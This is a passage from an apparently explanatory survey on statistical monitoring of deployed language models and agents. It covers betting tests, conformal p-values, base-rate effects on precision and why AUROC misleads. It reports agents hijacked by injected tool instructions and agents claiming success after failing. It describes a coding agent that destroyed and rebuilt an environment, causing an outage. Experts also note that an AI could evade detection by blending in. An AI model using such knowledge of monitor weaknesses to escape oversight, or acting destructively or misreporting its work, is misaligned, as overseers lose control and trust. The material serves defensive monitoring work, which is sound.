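Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply betting to the question of whether a language model has changed since an earlier version. The tester gives both versions the same prompts and scores each response between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. If b is the old version's score and b′ the new version's, the wealth is multiplied by

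(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the old version. The tolerance ε is the largest difference the tester will ignore. If the average of φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most ε, the average of the top line is at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε. The tester therefore can't expect to win unless the difference exceeds the tolerance.

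The tester needs continued access to the old version, which an outside auditor may not have.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With no tolerance and α = 5%, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 responses. It needed fewer responses for versions that had changed more. When they compared a model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, although they repeated the comparison only 24 times per model.

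Like Karvonen and colleagues, Richter and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance by measuring a harmless change. In a translation experiment, they used the difference between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in its prompt. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from Aya 23, a much better translator, in nearly every run after 100 samples. They warn that the test isn't designed for isolated changes, such as a fault that appears only after a rare trigger phrase. It also needs a reliable score for the behaviour being tested, and nobody has one yet for some important behaviours, such as deception.

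#### Betting on conformal p-values

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines betting with weighted conformal p-values. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tester can bet that they will be unusually small. One of its bets multiplies the tester's wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.02 gives a factor of 1.48 and a p-value of 0.9 gives 0.6. Even with the smallest possible p-values, it takes eight observations to reach a wealth of 20, so this bet is better at detecting lasting changes than single strange cases.

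The weights are meant to let the monitor adapt to mild changes and raise an alarm for serious ones. Prinster and colleagues use the example of a system that predicts the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If more young adults come to the hospital, the system can still predict their risk well, and reweighting the earlier patients avoids an unnecessary alarm. If patients are much older than any in the calibration data, reweighting fails and the monitor should raise an alarm. It should also raise one if a new infection makes children unusually ill, because the same patient details then imply a different risk.

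A second betting process uses only the patients' details. If it detects no change but the main monitor raises an alarm, the relation between those details and risk has probably changed, although the second process could have missed a change in the patients. Comparing the two results helps the operator decide what to fix.

#### Watching for a change that comes late

A single run of bets reacts slowly if the change happens after a long normal period. In the refusal example, 200 sessions with 20 refusals reduce the wealth to about 0.0007. If the refusal rate then jumps to 20%, the wealth takes roughly 230 more sessions to reach 20, instead of the 70 it would take if the betting started at the change.

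Zhou and colleagues use a method called an e-detector, which adds a new unit of wealth at every step:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) · (1 + λrₜ)

Mₜ is the total wealth after observation t, λ is the size of the bet and rₜ is its return. With the odds from the refusal example, Mₜ can never fall below 8/9, so the monitor can always respond to a new change.

The guarantee is weaker because adding wealth forever makes a false alarm inevitable. If the alarm threshold is 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 observations. A threshold of 20 would only guarantee an average of at least 20.

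Zhou and colleagues' method works without the old version of the system, which Richter and colleagues' method needs. A classifier learns from the stream what might have changed, and the return is its score for the newest observation minus its average score on a calibration set from before the change. This average is an estimate, so the guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows very large. In their experiments, a calibration set of 30 cases was enough to keep false alarms at least as rare as intended.

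Researchers tested the method on clinical notes from the 60 days before and after an AI scribe's model update in one hospital department. Monitors that learnt what to look for detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed measure. One version, which used a language model to turn possible changes into yes-or-no questions, showed that doctors had to restructure drafts or delete irrelevant content less often after the update. Many of the doctors confirmed that the notes had improved.

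The null hypothesis is still that normal observations are independent and follow one unchanging distribution, so a seasonal change in patients would eventually trigger an alarm too. The experiment provides little evidence of how often that would happen, because Zhou and colleagues drew the notes for their test streams from a period before one known update and a period after it.

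## What does a flag establish?

A small p-value is evidence that the suspect is unusual, not that it did anything harmful. The probability of harm also depends on how common harmful behaviour is.

Suppose the company with 40 deployments uses a test with α = 5% that catches 80% of faulty deployments. If one deployment in five is faulty, 80% of the flagged ones will be faulty. If only one in 100 is faulty, the figure drops to 14%.

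### Rare failures

Harmful runs of an agent may be much rarer than that. Suppose an operator screens 10,000 runs, five of them bad, with a detector that has a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches 80% of bad runs. The detector flags four of the bad runs and about 100 of the 9,995 others, so only about 4% of the flags are correct. In general,

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of runs that are bad (the base rate), D is the share of bad runs that the detector catches, and F is the false-alarm rate.

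A flag still raises the chance that a run is bad from one in 2,000 to one in 26. But a better detection rate would hardly raise precision, because even perfect detection would give only five true alarms for every 100 false ones, instead of four. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.04%, which with conformal p-values requires about 2,500 calibration runs.

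In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions, as *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts. At that time, detectors based on data mining had false-alarm rates of one in 1,000 at best. In 2022, most machine-learning detectors had rates of around one in 100.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of bad runs at the low false-alarm rates that operators need. Suppose detector A gives 84% of bad runs a higher score than any normal run, and scores the rest at random. Detector B scores every bad run above 92% of normal runs but below the other 8%. Both have an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold that flags 1% of normal runs, A catches about 84% of the bad ones and B catches none.

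Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a real example that resembles detector B. The monitor used a language model's activations to predict whether an agent would carry out an attacker's instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922 over individual attempts. Gao then grouped the attempts into cases of up to ten and set a threshold in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate per case. The monitor detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 0 to about 9%. Two related monitors with thresholds meant for a 10% false-alarm rate had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%, which Gao attributes to a mismatch between the calibration and test cases.

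A monitor's alarms can even improve when its AUROC falls. In an experiment on predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor to perform well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao calls this result exploratory because the test results were already known.

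Published precision figures can mislead too, because test sets usually contain far more bad runs than an operator would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations, including those of *TraceAegis*, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. On the clinic agent, about 97% of the flags from *TraceAegis* were correct when half the runs were abnormal. If only 2% of runs were abnormal and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 37% of its flags would be correct.

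Abbasi and colleagues then calculated what several detectors would do if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions:

| Detector's evidence | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and general behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Order of tool calls and general behaviour | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
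| A language model's judgement of each action | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 7.3% |

The first two detectors were trained on labelled attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to anomaly scores. Precision also depends on how hard the harmless sessions are to tell from attacks. The first detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", the harmless sessions that are difficult to distinguish. Its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

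A text classifier did far better on the same data, with an AUROC of 0.999 and no false alarms. But it had largely learnt to recognise the templates used to generate the sessions. On a second benchmark, its AUROC was 0.520 and it flagged nothing.

### Which figures to report

An operator needs to know how many bad runs the detector catches at a stated false-alarm rate, how many alarms to expect each day, and how uncertain these figures are. Suppose a tester fixes a threshold in advance, then tries it on 50 known bad runs and 1,000 new normal ones. The detector catches 40 of the bad runs and flags 10 of the normal ones. The report could say:

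- The detector caught 80% of the bad runs (95% interval 67% to 89%).
- It flagged 1% of the normal runs (0.5% to 1.8%).
- With 10,000 runs a day, this means about 100 false alarms (54 to 183).
- If five runs in 10,000 are bad, about 4% of alarms will be correct. If 100 are bad, about 45% will be.

The last item gives two base rates because the operator rarely knows the true one. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend reporting false-alarm rates separately for each kind of harmless session.

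*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by language models, assumes a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative only if the monitor misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. A monitor that misses exactly 25% would need a false-alarm rate of 2.8% or less to meet the second requirement. None of the models tested met both requirements.

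The precision a detector needs depends on what the operator does with a flag. If acting on a correct flag has benefit B and acting on a false one does harm C, acting is worthwhile when precision exceeds C/(B + C). If a false flag wastes 15 minutes of a reviewer's time and a correct one saves ten hours of repairs, the break-even precision is 2.4%, so even the detector with 4% precision is useful. If the operator automatically stops every flagged run, and stopping a good run does as much damage as letting a bad one continue, the break-even precision is 50%.

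*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) applies this idea to language models that reconsider a step of their reasoning when an outside monitor flags it. False flags can disrupt correct reasoning, so at least 56% to 59% of flags had to be correct for the monitor to improve Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy overall. Another model could benefit even when more than 70% of the flags were wrong.

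In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Advani tested a detector for agents that claim success after failing. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs people review, not to trigger action without human review. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes (95% interval 63% to 80%), and half the flags were correct, so about 7% of the runs were false successes. If only five runs in 10,000 were false successes and the detector's error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

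### Unusual and unacceptable behaviour

An unusual run can be acceptable, even if bad (harmful or faulty) runs tend to look unusual, as the examples so far have assumed. The first customer to write in Welsh may trigger an alarm, and so may an agent that finds a quicker way to process a refund.

Onnes argues that a model of observed behaviour can't replace a description of intended behaviour. If a bank trains one model on past records to make loan decisions and another on the same records to monitor it, the second model will resemble the first. If the past decisions were unfair, both models may treat unfair decisions as normal. A very improbable output also isn't necessarily odd, because each output becomes less probable as the number of possible outputs grows. Almost any specific 50-word reply is improbable, including an ordinary one.

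Onnes therefore proposes that people write down what they expect of a system and have the monitor check the system's outputs against those expectations. For instance, a hospital could give the monitor its own treatment protocols, which a system trained on data from many hospitals may not follow. Such rules can catch behaviour that is common but wrong, although someone must first decide what the system should do.

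Comparing systems with each other also can't reveal a fault that they all share. If all 40 of the company's deployments disclose too much about customers, none will stand out. *Signals in the Noise* warns that software suppliers may run the same agent for hundreds of organisations, so a fault in the agent can reach all of them. Clients can't see what happens at other organisations, and the supplier has no obligation to tell them. The supplier could compare the agent's behaviour across all its clients and still find nothing unusual. To find such a fault, a tester needs a standard from outside the group, such as written rules, an older version of the agent or human judgements of its work.

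*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method that looks for harmful changes rather than any change. The method estimates how well the deployed system is performing by combining a small number of human labels with labels from another model. In a question-answering experiment, its false-alarm rate stayed below the target of 15%, and more accurate labelling models made the estimates more precise. An operator using this method can ignore a harmless change in customers' questions, but must be able to define a wrong answer.

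### Anomalies or known threats?

The disagreement in *Signals in the Noise* over anomaly detection and hand-written signatures involves very few people. Of the 14 experts interviewed, three discussed how to recognise an AI system acting outside human control, and the researchers report that all three favoured anomaly detection. A security engineer made the case for signatures, saying of years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that".

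The two views are partly compatible, because nobody can write a signature for a threat they haven't imagined. The study describes a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that received a routine task, then deleted and rebuilt the whole environment, causing a 13-hour outage without triggering standard security alarms. The agent was allowed to make such changes, so there was no break-in for a signature to match. The engineer's experience is still relevant, since a detector for unknown threats is of little use if its false alarms overwhelm the people who check them.

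Whether a detector flags a new threat depends largely on whether the threat looks unusual in the features it measures. The three experts doubted that timing would help, because an AI system could imitate human working hours. They had more confidence in outputs, such as an agent doing far more than its task requires or using very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. One of them warned that a sufficiently advanced system could blend in with normal activity. When the study appeared in June 2026, the researchers knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous AI attack, so these opinions were untested. An operator can sensibly use signatures for known threats and send a limited number of anomalies to human reviewers.

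### Figures from practice

Snowflake, a data software company, has published a review of 610 sessions that its own monitor flagged during internal use of AI agents. The monitor flags sessions that look dangerous and does not measure how far they are from a reference set.

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
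| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if every unresolved session turned out to be a real problem, only 8% of the flags would be correct. Much of the authorised work, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, resembled an attack. Snowflake found that the monitor's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing the context. The figures don't show how often an anomaly detector would be right. They also don't show how many dangerous sessions the monitor missed, because the reviewers examined only flagged sessions. Snowflake says the figures don't represent accuracy in production.

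A November 2026 survey suggests that many organisations struggle to define normal behaviour for agents. IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior* reports that the survey covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Nearly half said their organisations were not at all effective at setting and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective, according to Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*. The survey's sponsor, Abnormal AI, sells software for detecting unusual behaviour, and in *when the agent does exactly what you asked* it promotes baselines as a way to catch actions that nobody had written a rule for.

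About 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software accounts and agents than from people. This self-assessment doesn't fit well with their other answers, since only about half had baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. The most common obstacles to wider use of baselines were false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity.

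### From a flag to evidence

Someone has to read the record of a flagged run to find out whether it was harmful. Snowflake's reviewers looked at the original request, the agent's actions, any authorisation and the outcome, which let them establish who had set the goal, whether the agent had stayed within its permissions and whether anything serious had happened. An operator has to save this information in advance. As Help Net Security explains, a log may record that an agent opened a file but not whether its task gave it a reason to. It may also be unclear which agent acted if the agent existed for only a few seconds.

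A second detector run on the same record will probably repeat some of the first one's false alarms, such as a normal run that looked strange because the customer made a rare request. In the example with 104 flags, a second detector with the same error rates would leave about three true alarms and one false one only if the two detectors made independent mistakes. The operator can instead repeat the task several times in a test environment to see whether the agent does the same thing again.

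New sessions can confirm that a flagged deployment has a high refusal rate, but they can't explain why. To find the reason, the company should read the deployment's 32 refusals mixed with refusals from other deployments, preferably without knowing which is which. Suppose 15 of the 32 were responses to requests for investment advice, which the client's instructions forbid. The other 17 would amount to 8.5% of the deployment's sessions, close to the reference average, so it is probably behaving as intended. If the 15 were instead responses to ordinary refund requests that the agent should have accepted, the company has found a fault, regardless of the p-value.

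Harmless explanations are easy to invent, so the company should test them too. If the ban on investment advice explains the high refusal rate, a copy of the agent without that instruction should refuse far fewer of the same requests. The company should also check whether the agent has different software or tools from the reference set, or whether someone changed how it records refusals.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs can show whether the detector misses many failures, but it reveals little about very rare failures. If a reviewer reads 300 of the 9,896 unflagged runs and finds nothing wrong, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad runs is about 1%, so almost 100 of the unflagged runs could still be bad.
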